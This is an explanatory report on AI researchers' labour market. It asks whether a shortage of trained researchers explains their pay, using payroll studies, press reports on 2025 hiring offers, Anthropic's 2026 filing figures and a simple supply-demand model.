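# Does a Shortage of AI Researchers Explain Their Pay?

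## The shortage claim and the people it is about

AI researchers develop new methods or models in artificial intelligence. They are far fewer than the people who use AI systems at work or build products on them. The highest offers come from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An offer is usually a pay package of salary, bonus and company shares, often spread over several years. In 2025 top researchers at OpenAI regularly received packages of more than $10 million a year, according to sources in Reuters' *OpenAI, Google, xAI vie for superstar AI talent*, and Google DeepMind had offered some people $20 million a year, far more than universities pay.

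The usual explanation for AI researchers' high pay is that universities train too few of them, so companies must pay a great deal to hire one. Journalists, officials, recruiters and company founders have said for almost ten years that talent is scarce, though they have often meant quite different people by "talent".

### How the explanation works

The whole argument appeared in October 2017 in the New York Times' *Tech companies go for broke on AI talent*. Set out in steps, it runs like this:

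1. Universities turn out fewer new AI researchers than companies want to hire, and they cannot quickly turn out more, because a doctorate takes years.
2. Companies therefore compete for the same small pool of people.
3. The competition pushes up pay.

The newspaper added that hiring worsens the shortage, because some of the people companies hire are professors, and every professor who leaves makes it harder to train the next researchers.

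Economists say there is a shortage of workers when employers cannot hire as many people as they want at the pay now offered. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which can be that something is scarce or expensive. High pay alone does not show a shortage in the economists' sense. Diamonds are expensive, but there is no shortage of them, because anyone with the money can buy one.

It also matters whether the claim is about the stock of researchers (everyone able to do the work now) or the flow (the people who join or leave in a year). Universities affect the stock only through the flow, and slowly. Suppose 10,000 people can do a certain job and 500 graduates join them each year. If universities doubled their output, the stock a year later would be 11,000 instead of 10,500, less than 5 per cent larger. The doubling would also take years, because the median student in computer and information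 sciences needs seven years from the start of graduate school to finish a doctorate, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025).

In its January 2025 *AI Talent Report*, the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), which advises the US president, described two sources of AI workers besides new graduates: migration, and people with suitable training who switch into AI from other jobs. Better pay could, for example, draw back someone with a machine learning background who works in finance.

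The claim that there are too few AI researchers can mean at least three things. The broadest is that too few people leave university with any AI-related degree, including a bachelor's. A narrower one is that too few people finish doctorates. The narrowest is that too few people can lead frontier work, which means deciding how a lab should design and train its next model. Someone can believe any of these without the others, and they call for different remedies. Undergraduate scholarships would raise the number of graduates, but might do little for a lab that wants somebody who has already trained a very large model.

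### What it has to explain

The shortage claim most easily explains high pay across the whole occupation, since a general lack of trained people could produce it. The New York Times reported that by 2017 typical AI specialists, including some fresh from a doctorate and some with less education, could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and shares.

Extreme pay at the top is harder to explain by a shortage. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a newsletter article on the hiring contest of 2025, cited a Bloomberg report that Meta had hired Ruoming Pang, who oversaw AI models at Apple, for hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. Apple declined to make a counteroffer. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, at first turned down a Meta package that included bonuses worth $1.5 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal, and joined the company a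 few months later. If companies mainly lacked people with doctorates, pay should rise for everyone with the degree. That shortage would not obviously explain why one person with a doctorate gets many times what another gets.

AI companies also poach researchers from each other. In the summer of 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, who holds a Nobel Prize in chemistry, to Anthropic. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) described the leading companies as hiring from "the same small pool of researchers". That fits the second step of the argument well. But a move from one lab to another doesn't change the number of researchers, and companies would also poach if they only wanted particular people or what those people had learned at a rival.

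Professors have been leaving universities too. In 2017, six of the University of Washington's 20 AI professors were on full or partial leave to work for outside companies. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that the labs still draw professors and students away from universities. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, use US payroll records to show that departures rose as industry pay rose. At least at first, these departures look more like a result of high pay than a cause of it, because a professor who joins a lab immediately adds to the supply of researchers in industry, while the resulting loss of graduates comes some years later.

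The weak market for young programmers is awkward for the shortage claim. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on the field, finds that employment among the youngest software developers has fallen since 2024 even as AI hiring overall has grown. It links the slow entry-level market to the automation of coding tasks, and notes that enrolment in computer science at four-year US universities fell by 11 per cent between 2024 and 2025. If employers were short of graduates with any AI-related degree, many of these young people should have found work easily. But a shortage of people able to lead frontier work is compatible with weak demand for young programmers.

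### Who has made the claim, and about whom

The 2017 argument relied on an estimate that fewer than 10,000 people in the world had the skills for serious AI research. The New York Times reported this figure, citing Element AI, a Montreal company, which later explained that it had searched only for people active at academic AI conferences in the previous seven years. By February 2018, Element AI had a new estimate of about 22,000 researchers, which the Bloomberg journalist Jeremy Kahn examined in IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018). This estimate counted people on LinkedIn with a doctorate earned since 2015, coding skills, and terms such as "deep learning" in their profiles. Without the 2015 cut-off, the figure rose to as many as 90,000. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had meanwhile estimated that there were 200,000 to 300,000 people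 in AI worldwide, because it counted practitioners in industry as well as researchers.

About 3,000 of the 22,000 people Element AI counted were looking for work, which seems inconsistent with a severe shortage, though some of them may already have had jobs. Kahn also pointed out that the company benefited from making talent look rare, because its customers were firms that doubted they could hire their own teams. Its chief executive, Jean-François Gagné, answered that he wanted governments and universities to train more people. "The talent shortage is real," he said. He expected new bachelor's and master's courses to ease it, but not for at least three or four years. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and a prominent AI researcher, had been more pessimistic in the New York Times, saying, "It takes many years to train a Ph.D."

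Gagné was describing people who can build AI systems for an ordinary company, while Bengio was describing researchers. The courses that Gagné hoped for have since multiplied, and pay at the top has kept climbing. Demand also grew, so this does not refute him, but it is a reason for some caution when others propose more courses now.

The causal claim soon became common. In 2018 MIT Technology Review's *AI experts’ salaries are topping $1 million* stated flatly that a shortage of experts was "driving salaries into the stratosphere". Its example was OpenAI, then a nonprofit, which had paid one top researcher more than $1.9 million in 2016.

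Officials used a much wider definition of AI talent. The CEA defined it as "the human capital necessary for the production of AI systems", which includes chip engineers and data-centre technicians as well as researchers. The CEA argued that supply was lagging behind demand. Advertisements for AI-software jobs grew by 31.7 per cent a year from 2015 to 2022, while doctorates in related fields grew by 2.9 per cent a year and bachelor's degrees by 8.2 per cent. It cautioned that figures for advertisements and degrees are too different for their levels to be compared, and that it could not split demand by degree. Advertisements are also an imperfect measure of demand for researchers, because an employer may list "neural networks" as a required skill for a job that doesn't involve developing new models.

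The National Academies' committee, which studied doctorates in all of computing, reached a more mixed view in the same year. It judged that supply was largely keeping pace with demand for research staff at leading universities and in industrial research. The unfilled posts were at universities that concentrate on teaching and in national-security work. The committee also wrote that the size of any gap can't be measured because there are no direct data on demand, and it relied in part on testimony from experts who disagreed. Even so, its careful finding is evidence against the idea that a shortage of doctorates explains pay in industry. Computing is a much larger field than AI, however, so the finding may not hold for AI researchers.

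The broadest meaning is the most common in Congress. In a March 2026 statement from Senator Moran's office, Senator Maria Cantwell said, "Demand for AI expertise is already high and will continue to grow." She was supporting a bill that would fund scholarships, fellowships and AI centres for students at all levels. The money would go through the National Science Foundation (NSF), whose own plans for the AI research workforce cover people who apply AI or work alongside it.

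Employers' surveys define AI talent even more loosely. In February 2026, the staffing company ManpowerGroup's *Global Talent Shortage Reaches Turning Point as AI Skills Claim Top Spot* reported that AI skills had become the hardest for employers to find, based on a survey of 39,000 employers in 41 countries. HRTech Edge's *AI Talent Shortage Hits Tipping Point* puts developing AI models and applications at 20 per cent and "AI literacy" (roughly, understanding what AI does and how to use it) at 19 per cent. Because literacy ranks almost level with development, the survey provides very little evidence about the pay of people who invent new methods. ManpowerGroup also earns its money by finding staff for employers, so it may benefit from reports of a shortage.

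Recruiters at the top of the market have nearly the opposite group in mind, people valued for things a university degree doesn't certify. *The AI Researcher Wars*, by the executive-search firm Odgers, describes a shift from academic output towards practical results, with a premium on people who can build and lead teams. Reuters' sources described an elite whose members could determine whether a model succeeds or fails.

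Perhaps the clearest complaint of a shortage comes from outside the labs. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and what risks they carry. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money to become many times larger but was held back by the supply of talent, according to *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. METR had 35 staff and was advertising posts at up to $503,000 a year. An employer with money and empty posts fits the economists' definition of a shortage exactly. Yet METR competes for much the same people as companies that can pay several times as much, so its empty posts may reflect the labs' offers as much as the number of people who can do the work.

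### How many people there are

Much of the disagreement over scarcity comes from counting different people as AI talent. Two of the figures below are based on publications. Akcigit and colleagues linked paper authors to US Census Bureau employment records, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* used authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

| Count | Place and time | Whom it includes | What it misses or mixes in | Source |
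|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 | US, 2022 (flow) | Doctorates that universities filed under "artificial intelligence" | Misses most AI doctorates, which universities file under broader headings | CEA |
| 1,484 | US, 2022 (flow) | Doctorates filed under "computer science" | Mixes in other specialisms; misses mathematics and related fields | CEA |
| 442 | US and Canada, 2024 (flow) | New AI doctorates with a known job in industry, academia or government | Misses departments that did not answer the survey | Stanford HAI |
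| About 6,030 | US, 2024 (flow) | Doctorates in all fields related to AI software | Mixes in many people who do no AI research | Stanford HAI |
| 42,000 | US, 2001–2021 (everyone observed) | Researchers who published mostly in AI or adjacent fields, linked to payroll records | Misses people who never publish and authors without a match | Akcigit and colleagues |
| 25,677 | Worldwide, 2025 (one conference) | All authors of the 5,823 papers accepted at NeurIPS | Misses staff who did not publish there; mixes leaders with minor co-authors | Carnegie Endowment |
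| A few dozen to about 1,000 | Frontier labs, 2025 (stock) | People whom insiders regard as decisive | Has no fixed definition | Reuters |

The figure of 205 is the easiest to misuse. Stanford HAI explains that universities have had an official code for degrees in artificial intelligence and robotics, but very few use it, and most record their students under general computing. So 205 mostly reflects how universities classify their degrees. The CEA made the same point when it added the 1,484 computer scientists and mentioned thousands more in fields like mathematics.

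The 442 graduates come from the Taulbee survey, in which the Computing Research Association asks North American departments about their students. Of these, 288 went to industry, 145 to academia and 9 to government. The published percentages imply about 17 more who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation. Over the past 25 years an average of 73 per cent of US departments with doctoral programmes have answered the survey, so the true number is probably higher, though not by enough to reach 6,030. Both figures appear in the same report and are for the same year, but the larger one, almost fourteen times the other, follows the CEA's list of relevant subjects, which includes applied mathematics.

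The 42,000 figure needs more care because it covers people observed over two decades, not a stock on one date or a yearly flow. Akcigit and colleagues included everyone whose most frequent field of publication was AI or a neighbouring subject, such as mathematical optimisation, and followed them through payroll data. They matched 63 per cent of author-paper pairs. Their method tends to miss authors who live more than 50 miles from the institution on the paper, and some doctoral students whose stipends leave no payroll record. Dividing 442 by 42,000 would not give a valid replacement rate because the two figures define an AI researcher differently and cover different places and years.

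Carnegie's analysts treat NeurIPS authors as elite talent, the "Navy Seals" of the field, and studied more than 10,000 of them in detail. Their method allows comparisons from one conference to the next, which helps track where researchers train and work. But it includes far too many people to be a good measure of who receives eight-figure offers. Even the highest estimate insiders gave Reuters is about one twenty-fifth of the number of authors at that one conference.

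Any count of authors also misses people when their pay is highest. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who moved permanently from a university to industry wrote 65 per cent fewer papers a year afterwards. Their payroll data still cover those researchers after the move, but a conference list does not, and neither source includes someone who went straight into a lab and never published. For the people whose packages make the news, the only available figure comes from eight sources who spoke to Reuters, and it varies by a factor of more than ten.

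## What AI researchers earn, and how many leave universities for it

The best evidence on what AI researchers earn comes from US payroll records and ends in 2021. Akcigit and colleagues were the first to link those records to academic papers on AI. Evidence on pay since then comes from company filings, job advertisements and press reports, which are harder to interpret, mainly because so much of the pay now comes as shares.

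### How the study matched papers to payrolls

The papers come from Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of academic publications. The pay comes from a Census Bureau database of the wage records that employers send to state unemployment insurance offices, which covers more than 95 per cent of private-sector employment in the United States. No shared identifier links an author to an employee. Names are not enough either, since many people share one and 16 per cent of authors appear with a single letter for their first or last name. The researchers therefore used the employer as well:

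1. For each author of each paper, they searched for people with that name living within 50 miles of the institution on the paper. This often gave several candidates.
2. They found the institution in the Census Bureau's register of employers.
3. They kept the candidate who had a job with that employer within two years of the paper's publication.

Suppose a paper lists a Daniel Novak at Stanford. Several people with that name may live nearby, but probably only one was on Stanford's payroll at the time. The method found at least one author for 81 per cent of papers.

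In the study, an AI researcher is anyone who published mostly in one of seven fields: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, pattern recognition, natural language processing, mathematical optimisation or data science. Researchers enter the data with their first paper. Job titles don't matter, so someone who wrote three papers on computer vision as a student and now runs a sales team still counts. "Industry" means any employer other than a university or similar school, including hospitals and banks as well as technology companies.

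Each annual pay figure is four times a person's average quarterly pay in their best-paid job that year, converted to 2015 dollars. The average includes only quarters in which the person also worked for the same employer in the quarters before and after.

These earnings include salary, bonuses, exercised options, and vested shares (those the employee fully owns). They exclude unexercised options and any gain or loss on shares after vesting. A signing bonus paid in someone's first weeks is probably excluded too, because the first quarter of a job doesn't meet the rule above. Top pay in industry is therefore likely to be higher than the study's figures. The figures for university researchers' outside income are also too low, because consulting fees usually go on a different tax form.

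If a company promises a researcher $1 million in shares and the price doubles before they vest, the payroll record will show $2 million. Technology shares rose a great deal in the 2010s, so some of the measured growth in top pay must come from rising share prices rather than higher offers, though payroll totals don't show how much.

### Pay from 2001 to 2021

| Group | Rank in pay | 2001 | 2021 | Change |
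|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in industry | Top 1% | $595,000 | $1,940,000 | +226% |
| AI researchers in universities | Top 1% | $301,000 | $392,000 | +30% |
| AI researchers in industry | Top 10% | $236,300 | $517,300 | +119% |
| AI researchers in universities | Top 10% | $183,500 | $185,700 | +1% |
| All scientists in industry | Top 1% | $835,100 | $1,254,000 | +50% |
| All scientists in universities | Top 1% | $398,900 | $528,600 | +33% |

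The figures are yearly earnings in 2015 dollars. "Top 1%" means the pay that one researcher in a hundred exceeds, not the average of those above it. To protect confidentiality, the study averaged the earnings of eleven people around that threshold. It counted about 22,500 AI researchers in industry around 2020, so about 225 of them earned $1.94 million or more. Pay packages of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars are far above that threshold, and the study does not estimate their size.

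At the top 1 per cent threshold, the pay gap between industry and universities for AI researchers grew from $294,000 to about $1.5 million. Akcigit and colleagues report that this gap grew by 400 per cent for AI researchers and 75 per cent for scientists as a whole, but they calculated both percentages from rounded figures. The unrounded figures in the table give about 427 and 66 per cent, a slightly larger contrast.

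In 2001, AI researchers at the top of industry earned less than other scientists at the same rank. By 2021, they earned over 50 per cent more. A general rise in what companies pay scientists cannot explain this change, so the cause was mostly specific to AI. The timing fits, since top pay began to climb steeply in the early 2010s, around the time that AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and large companies began investing heavily in such methods.

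Pay nearer the middle rose much less than pay at the top. Between 2001–2010 and 2011–2021, average pay in industry rose by about 30 per cent for AI researchers, from $120,000 to $158,000 for men and from $88,000 to $113,000 for women. For all scientists in industry, it rose by roughly 15 per cent. These averages are geometric means, which a few enormous incomes raise much less than they raise an ordinary average. They are therefore a reasonable guide to typical pay, and typical AI researchers probably did gain on other scientists. A general shortage of trained people could explain that moderate gain fairly easily.

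In universities, average pay for AI researchers rose from $73,000 to $87,000, but fell by 22 per cent after adjusting for inflation. Average pay for all university scientists in the same data fell by only 0.8 per cent, close to the 0.7 per cent fall in official figures for faculty salaries. Akcigit and colleagues think the drop was larger in AI because the field's rapid growth brought in many doctoral students and part-time teachers, whose low recorded earnings pulled down the average.

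### How many left, and where they went

The share of university AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2 per cent to 3.4 per cent over the 2010s and early 2020s. Most of the increase came from researchers under 40, whose rate rose from 4.4 per cent in 2010 to 6.6 per cent in 2021, while the rate among older researchers rose from 0.8 to 1.1 per cent. About 70 per cent of those who left were still in industry within five years.

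The study counted about 12,000 AI researchers in universities around 2020, so an annual departure rate of 3.4 per cent means only about 400 people leave each year. That is probably a little too high, because the 12,000 includes everyone seen in a university over a period rather than on one date. The number of AI researchers in industry grew by roughly 1,000 a year between 2010 and 2020, so departures from universities can account for less than half of that growth. Despite these departures, the number in universities also grew over the two decades, from about 3,800 to 12,000. Both increases are partly an artefact, because the counts exclude people who had stopped publishing before the payroll data begin, but it is hard to see how that alone could have tripled the university count.

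The study also counts doctoral students as university researchers if they have published a paper and earn wages as teaching or research assistants, so a student who graduates and joins Google counts as a departure from university to industry. Such moves also happen when universities successfully train people for industry. The study does not separate new graduates from established staff, but the moves are concentrated among the young, which suggests that graduates and junior researchers make up a large part of the total. The rise from 2.2 to 3.4 per cent is therefore rather weak evidence that companies are emptying universities of the people who teach.

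Young researchers increasingly moved to large, established companies, which the study defines as those more than 20 years old with more than 1,000 employees. The yearly rate of such moves among researchers under 40 rose from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent after 2017, while the rate of moves to all other employers stayed at 2.6 per cent. Akcigit and colleagues connect this increase with the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Transformers improve reliably with more data and computing power, and large companies had both.

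Some of the shift may come from how the categories are defined. Google began in 1998, so it would have passed the 20-year line in about 2018, and its later hires would have been counted in the other category. But if this explained the whole shift, moves to other employers should have fallen, and they did not.

Departures among young researchers began to accelerate after the recession ended in 2009, three years before the AlexNet breakthrough. The recovering job market probably explains part of this early rise.

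Other researchers kept their university posts and took a second job. The share of university AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9 per cent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 per cent in 2017–2021, and the share of earnings from second jobs in industry rose from 6.3 to 7.6 per cent. Among scientists generally, both shares barely changed. The true levels are likely higher because the data omit consulting fees.

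### What leaving does to pay

Comparing people who leave with people who stay would be misleading, since anyone who changes jobs tends to get a rise. Akcigit and colleagues instead compared researchers who moved from a university to industry with researchers who moved from one university to another. They used an event study, which lines people up by the year of their move and follows both groups for several years before and after it. In simplified form, the equation is:

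log pay = (person's usual level) + (average for the same field, age and year) + β(τ)

Here τ is the number of years since the move, and β(τ) is the extra change in pay among those who went to industry. The first term removes lasting differences between people, such as in ability. The second term means that a 32-year-old in computer vision is compared only with others of the same age in the same field and year.

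For AI researchers, the extra gain from joining a company rather than changing university was 34 per cent in the year of the move and 63 per cent three years later. The usual margin of error puts the later figure between about 54 and 73 per cent. For all scientists, the extra gain was 23 per cent. For example, if one researcher's pay rises from $100,000 to $200,000 on joining a company, and a similar researcher's pay rises from $100,000 to $123,000 on changing university, the extra gain is 63 per cent, because 200 divided by 123 is 1.63.

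The 63 per cent figure describes growth in pay, so it does not mean that people who leave end up earning 63 per cent more than those who change university. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, in its summary of the study, calls the comparison group "similar job switchers", but before moving, the leavers earned about 37 per cent less than that group. Judging by the size of the numbers, the averages were roughly $57,000 and $90,000 a year. A 63 per cent gain from the lower level brings the leavers about level with the others (0.63 × 1.63 = 1.03). This calculation is rough, because the starting averages make no allowance for age, but it fits the idea that many leavers were students or junior researchers moving into their first well-paid job.

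The comparison has other limits:

- People choose whether to move, and those with the best offers are the most likely to accept. The 63 per cent is what companies paid people who said yes. A typical professor might be offered less.
- The sample includes only people who spent four years in a university before the move and four years in industry from the year of the move. Those who soon returned, perhaps because the job or the pay disappointed them, are missing.
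- The moves took place between 2004 and 2018, before the contest for researchers that followed ChatGPT.

Before the moves, pay followed similar trends in the two groups of AI researchers, which supports comparing them. For scientists as a whole, the trends differed slightly, so the 23 per cent figure is a little less reliable.

The study used the same method to measure research output. Those who left wrote fewer papers and became 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year, from a starting point of 65 per cent. Their patents rose by 530 per cent, but from only about 0.06 a year each, or one patent a year for every 17 researchers, and the margin of error runs from roughly 120 to 1,700 per cent. The fall in publishing is the firmer result. It helps explain why industry's share of AI researchers could rise from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019 while its share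 of AI papers rose only from 27 to 32 per cent.

### The Meta offers of 2025

The offers that made AI pay famous came four years after the payroll data end. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a few people in senior roles had received offers of that size, and that the offers were not simply signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta that month, publicly denied that the three had received $100 million signing bonuses.

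Meta also disputed the largest figure, the $1.5 billion that the Wall Street Journal reported it had offered Andrew Tulloch. A spokesman called the newspaper's description of the offer "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch eventually joined Meta on terms that are not public.

Meta undoubtedly recruited well-known researchers from its rivals, and Bosworth conceded in his denial that a few of the offers were very large. The amounts are much less certain. Altman had reason to portray Meta as a company that had to buy loyalty, and Meta had reason to keep the next candidate from expecting $100 million. US companies must publish the pay of their most senior executives but not of their researchers, so filings are unlikely to show what Meta offered.

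Even an accurate total may be more than the researcher receives. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, notes that one of Meta's recruits, whose package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion, left in September 2026 after a year. If such a package vested evenly over four years, someone who left after one would keep about a quarter of it. Some contracts pay more at the start, but a total spread over several years still isn't comparable to one year's earnings in the Census study.

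### Ordinary pay in 2026, and what Anthropic's accounts show

There is little evidence on what an ordinary researcher at a frontier lab earns in 2026. Kabir writes that competition has pushed yearly pay for top talent into seven figures. METR, a nonprofit that competes with the labs for some of the same people, has advertised pay of up to $503,000, which suggests that the labs must often pay at least several hundred thousand dollars. The most detailed recent numbers cover all of Anthropic's staff, not just its researchers. They became public on 26 October, when Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US financial regulator in preparation for selling shares on the stock market.

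Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). An amended version of the filing, from 2 November, added results for the third quarter of 2026. The Chinese technology site behind IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026) reports that staff cost the company just over $1.7 billion in those three months, of which $1.1 billion was share-based pay. Dividing by 5,300 gives the following:

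| Cost, third quarter of 2026 | Whole company | Per employee | Per employee, at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share-based pay | $1.1 billion | $208,000 | $830,000 |
| Salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes | $0.6 billion | $113,000 | $450,000 |
| Total | $1.7 billion | $321,000 | $1,280,000 |

These averages are slightly too low, because Anthropic was growing quickly and had fewer than 5,300 people for most of the quarter. They also cover all employees, including lawyers, salespeople and office staff. Researchers probably earn more than the average, but the published totals do not show how much more.

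The $830,000 is an accounting cost, not a salary. Under US accounting rules, a company generally estimates the value of a share award on the day it makes the award, then spreads that cost over the years in which the award vests. If an employee receives 10,000 shares worth $40 each, vesting over four years, the company records a cost of $100,000 a year. The employee gets $800,000 if the price is $80 when the shares vest and $200,000 if it is $20, but the company's recorded cost totals $400,000 either way.

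Anthropic's first day on the stock market shows how large the difference can be. Its staff held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. Anthropic sold its shares to investors at $83, which made an average option worth about $80 and all the awards together worth around $235 billion. Trading opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The supply of AI researchers did not change that day, but between the sale and the close the awards gained roughly $41 billion, more than eight times the total staff costs Anthropic recorded for the first nine months of the year.

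The average option price of $2.91 also shows that employees received many of these options when the company was worth a small fraction of what it is now. The resulting fortunes are mostly a reward for joining early and staying. Someone who joined in late 2026 would have received awards priced near the current value and would gain only if the shares rose further. Cameron cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and that 600 early employees hold more than $100 million, so dividing $235 billion by 5,300 gives a very poor estimate of what a typical person has.

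Most of the money was still in unsold shares. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day. The price of the rest could fall before they sold them.

Anthropic's staff costs reached $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026, almost six times the figure for the same period a year earlier. Share-based pay alone rose by $1.9 billion. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic attributed the increase to having more employees, so the growth in total spending does not show that it paid more per person either. Staff costs also became easier for the company to afford, falling from more than twice its revenue in 2023 to 15 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to IT之家.

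### How far to trust each kind of figure

The main kinds of evidence differ in accuracy and in what they measure, and even a very reliable source may measure something other than a researcher's pay.

| Kind of source | Best use | Main weakness | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax-based payroll records (Akcigit and colleagues) | Yearly earnings of researchers who publish, and moves between employers | End in 2021; leave out unexercised options | High |
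| Company filings (Anthropic) | Number of staff and total cost | Mix researchers with all other staff | High for totals, low for researchers' pay |
| Posted salary ranges (METR) | Salary on offer to new staff | Usually leave out shares; ranges can be wide | Medium |
| Press reports (Reuters, Wall Street Journal) | Who moved, and the rough scale of offers | Anonymous sources; totals may be the most a person could receive | Medium for moves, low for amounts |
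| Recruiters' claims (Odgers) | What employers ask for | Rarely come with data; recruiters gain from high pay | Low |

Employers have good reason to keep accurate payroll records, because their unemployment insurance tax is based on them. A company that misstates its costs when selling shares risks being sued by investors. People on both sides of a negotiation may want to exaggerate a pay package to a journalist, and they face no comparable penalty for doing so.

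Posted salary ranges are useful but incomplete evidence of what AI researchers earn. California, where most US frontier labs are based, requires employers with at least 15 staff to state the expected salary in job advertisements, but not the value of any shares. At Anthropic, share-based pay was almost two-thirds of the recorded cost of staff in the third quarter of 2026, so an accurate advertisement from a similar company could still leave out most of the pay package.

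Recruiters see real offers, so they could know more than anyone else about current pay. But their figures are likely to be higher than those for the market as a whole, even when reported honestly. Search firms often charge a percentage of the new employee's first-year pay, and the offers they see come from employers willing to pay for help with hiring.

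## How a shortage raises pay, and how to tell

Between the 2000s and the 2010s, AI researchers in US industry became both more numerous and better paid. A shortage of graduates cannot explain this on its own. If universities had trained fewer people while demand from employers stayed the same, pay would have risen, but companies would have employed fewer researchers. For both to rise, employers must have wanted more researchers at any given level of pay. Whether supply then grew too slowly is harder to tell, and requires a model of how supply and demand set pay together.

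### A simple model of pay

Blank and Stigler (1957) explain in *Demand and Supply* that economists use "demand" to mean how many workers employers want at each level of pay, and "supply" to mean how many people want the work at each level. In everyday speech, demand is a single number, such as 500 vacant posts. Suppose that at $100,000 a year employers want 1,200 researchers but only 800 people want the work, while at $150,000 both numbers are 1,000. At $100,000 there is a shortage of 400. Employers with empty posts offer more, which attracts some people and leads some employers to drop their hiring plans. At $150,000 the shortage is over, but pay is 50% higher.

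How far pay has to rise depends on how strongly each side responds. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which employers cut the number of researchers they want when pay rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the number of willing people grows. The model needs five quantities:

- w is the yearly growth of pay.
- D is the yearly growth in the number of researchers employers would want if pay stayed the same.
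- S is the yearly growth in the number of people who would do the work if pay stayed the same.
- η is the elasticity of demand, written as a positive number.
- ε is the elasticity of supply.

The result follows in four steps:

1. Higher pay puts some employers off, so the number they want grows by D − ηw.
2. Higher pay attracts some people, so the number willing to work grows by S + εw.
3. If employers can fill their posts at both the start and the end of the year, the two must be equal: D − ηw = S + εw.
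4. Rearranging gives w = (D − S) / (η + ε).

Pay grows by the gap between demand growth and supply growth, divided by the sum of the two elasticities. If demand grows by 10 per cent a year and supply by 4 per cent, and the elasticities are 1 and 0.5, pay rises by 6 / 1.5 = 4 per cent a year.

The elasticities are large when people and employers have good alternatives. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, a chapter in a 2000 report on forecasting the supply of scientists, gives examples. When people with doctorates are scarce, employers can give some of their tasks to technicians, buy software or move research abroad. Physicists who couldn't find suitable jobs in physics went into finance, and people can move into a growing field in the same way. Such changes take time, so both elasticities are probably smaller over one year than over ten. If they were 0.5 and 0.1 in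 the example above, pay would rise by 10 per cent a year instead of 4.

### What the payroll figures imply

Akcigit and colleagues counted about 7,500 AI researchers in industry in 2001–2010 and 18,000 in 2011–2021, while men's average pay rose from $120,000 to $158,000. Changes this large are easier to handle in log points, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two figures. For small changes, 0.01 log points is about 1 per cent. The number of researchers rose by ln(18,000 / 7,500) = 0.875 log points and men's average pay by ln(158 / 120) = 0.275.

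These figures show only where supply and demand met in each period. They don't show how far either schedule moved, which economists call the identification problem. To work backwards, one has to assume values for the elasticities. With 1 for demand and 0.5 for supply, which are round numbers rather than estimates, the shifts are:

- Demand: 0.875 + 1 × 0.275 = 1.15 log points. Companies employed 2.4 times as many researchers although each cost 32 per cent more, so at the old pay they would have wanted more still, about 3.2 times as many.
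- Supply: 0.875 − 0.5 × 0.275 = 0.74 log points. Some people came because pay was higher, so at the old pay the number would have grown less, to about 2.1 times its earlier level.

Other assumptions fit the same figures equally well:

| Elasticity of demand | Elasticity of supply | Researchers wanted at the old pay | Researchers available at the old pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.8 times as many | 2.3 times as many |
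| 1 | 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 2.1 times as many |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.2 times as many | 2.1 times as many |
| 1 | 2 | 3.2 times as many | 1.4 times as many |
| 1 | 3 | 3.2 times as many | 1.05 times as many |

With a supply elasticity of 0.2, supply nearly keeps up with demand. With an elasticity of 3, nearly all the additional researchers came for the higher pay. In every row, demand at the old pay grew to at least 2.4 times its earlier level, and supply at the old pay grew less.

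The head counts probably overstate growth, but an error in them would change both shifts by the same amount. It would not affect the gap between the shifts, which depends only on the rise in pay and the elasticities.

With elasticities of 1 and 0.5, that gap is 1.15 − 0.74 = 0.41 log points. Someone who blames universities can say that supply fell 0.41 short of demand, and someone who credits advances in AI can say that demand outran supply by 0.41. They are describing the same gap. Only the difference between D and S enters the formula, so pay figures cannot settle which of the two was at fault. To call supply too small, one has to say how much would have been enough, and several benchmarks are possible:

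- **Pay stays the same.** Companies would have wanted about 23,700 researchers at the old pay, and about 15,700 people would have been available. By this standard supply was 8,000 short.
- **Pay rises no faster than for other scientists in industry, about 15 per cent.** This would have required about 20,600 researchers in industry, or 2,600 more than there were.
- **Supply grows as fast as in most occupations.** Supply at the old pay roughly doubled in about ten years, or 7 per cent a year. Few occupations grow that quickly, so by this standard there was no shortfall at all.
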